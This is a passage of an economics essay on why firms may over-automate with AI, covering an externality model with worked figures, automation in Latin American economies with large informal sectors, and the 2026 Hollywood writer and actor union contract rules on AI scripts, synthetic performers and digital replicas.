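Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues that found that firms under scrutiny over labour issues invest in AI automation rather than other kinds of IT. Scrutiny may make employing people more expensive, but it can also damage a firm's reputation, so the result does not isolate the effect of wages. A better test would track a firm's spending on AI after a change in pay that the firm did not choose, such as one set by a new industry-wide union agreement.

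### Too much automation without a wedge

*The AI Layoff Trap* gives a different reason why firms might automate too much. Displaced workers have less to spend, which reduces sales across the industry. The firm that automates keeps all of the cost saving but bears only a fraction of the lost sales. With N identical firms, each automates a share of its tasks equal to

(s − ℓ / N) / k

Here s is the saving on each task, ℓ is the industry's loss of sales for each task automated, and k measures how quickly integration becomes more expensive as a firm automates more. The firms' combined profits would be highest at (s − ℓ) / k.

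If AI costs 30 per cent of a $27 wage, the saving, s, is $18.90. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume, for illustration, that workers spend half their income on the industry's product and that displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost pay, so the lost sales, ℓ, are $9.45. With ten firms and k set at $27, each firm automates about two-thirds of its tasks. Combined profits would be highest at 35 per cent, which a monopolist would choose because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

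Firms can automate too much even when AI costs far less than the worker's alternative, so that a wage wedge no longer affects their choice. In the model, flexible wages can lower pay and delay the point at which this starts, but only a tax on automation removes the problem. In this example, the tax would be about $8.50 a task, which is the loss that each firm imposes on its rivals.

The size of the problem depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they moved straight into $20 jobs, they would lose $7 an hour and spend $3.50 less on the industry's product. The gap between what firms do and what would maximise their combined profits would shrink from about 32 percentage points to 12.

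It is also less clear that the economy as a whole loses. In the basic model, firms produce the same amount after automating, and lower spending reduces prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count firms' profits and workers' money income, but not customers' gain from paying less for the same goods.

### Economies with many informal jobs

In much of Latin America, about half of workers have informal jobs, outside labour law and the tax system. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models such an economy, in which formal firms use workers, equipment and imported AI, while informal businesses use only labour.

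If AI can easily replace formal workers, a 1 per cent fall in its price means formal firms need fewer workers and the informal sector absorbs more people. If AI makes formal workers more useful, the same fall increases formal employment, wages and investment. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite estimates by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank that 2 to 5 per cent of the region's jobs face a serious risk of automation, and that AI could make workers more productive in 8 to 14 per cent of jobs.

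The model cannot show whether formal wage rules encourage firms to use AI, because it assumes that people move freely between the formal and informal sectors until pay is equal. A minimum wage or union agreement that applied only to formal jobs would keep formal pay above informal pay. Workers whom AI pushed into informal work would then lose that extra pay, and formal firms might adopt AI even if it cost more than those workers could earn informally.

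### Hollywood's contracts on AI

American screenwriters and film and television actors have negotiated some of the most detailed union rules on AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030. WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026) reports that members approved it with 90 per cent of the vote.

During the 2023 negotiations, Hollywood writers feared that studios would produce first drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) notes that revisions pay much less than original material. If some of the higher pay for drafting is a rent, studios would have most reason to automate drafting. The 2023 contract stopped studios from treating AI text as source material, which makes it harder for them to reclassify a new script as a revision.

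The 2026 contract keeps these protections. Studios must also notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems, and the union can ask to discuss payment for writers. Another new rule, which is not specific to AI, sets a minimum fee of $57,500 for replacing substantially all of a high-budget film script. This limits what a studio could save by using AI for a poor first draft and paying a writer to start again.

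The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, wanted to make AI performers as expensive as human ones. It was expected to propose that studios pay the equivalent of an actor's wage into a fund when they use a "synthetic", an AI-generated character that is not a copy of a real actor. People called this the "Tilly tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios rejected the idea because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical. The union had already won a similar rule for commercials. According to The A.V. Club, that rule requires producers to pay 1.5 times the usual session fee, plus benefit contributions.

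A fee equal to the actor's whole wage would prevent both useful and wasteful automation. Suppose an actor earns $1,200 a day and could earn $700 elsewhere. Using a synthetic performer that does the job equally well for $300 would save the economy $400, but a $1,200 fee would raise the studio's cost to $1,500, more than the actor's wage. A fee of $500, equal to the actor's rent (the $1,200 wage minus the $700 available elsewhere), would let the studio use the $300 synthetic but stop it from using one that cost $900.

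Instead of a fee, the actors' contract for July 2026 to June 2030 limits when studios can use AI. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the main terms:

- **Synthetics.** A studio must notify the union and bargain before it uses one in a human role. The synthetic must bring "significant additional value" compared with both an actor and a digital replica of an actor. If a studio breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than the actor's pay.
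- **Digital replicas.** A studio that uses a replica it did not create must pay at least the day rate for an actor. From July 2027, it will also need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica.
- **Strikes.** Studios may not use an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.

The day rate removes most of what a studio would save on pay by using an existing replica, though the studio can still save on travel and filming time. The strike rule protects the union's bargaining power, because a studio that could keep filming with replicas would lose less from a strike. Unlike the port contract, which sets staffing levels for particular cranes, the actors' contract does not define its standard of "significant additional value." TheWrap reports that the two sides did not agree on what the phrase means.

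Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that bargaining and arbitration over a synthetic would take about a month, and that uncertainty about the result would itself deter studios. This could discourage useful projects as well as wasteful ones.

There is still little evidence on the effects of these contracts. The actors' terms began only in July 2026. If studios use few synthetics in the next few years, the reason could be the technology's limits or audiences' dislike of it rather than the contracts. Job counts will not isolate the contracts' effects either, because WGA says that a contraction of the industry had already reduced the number of writing jobs.
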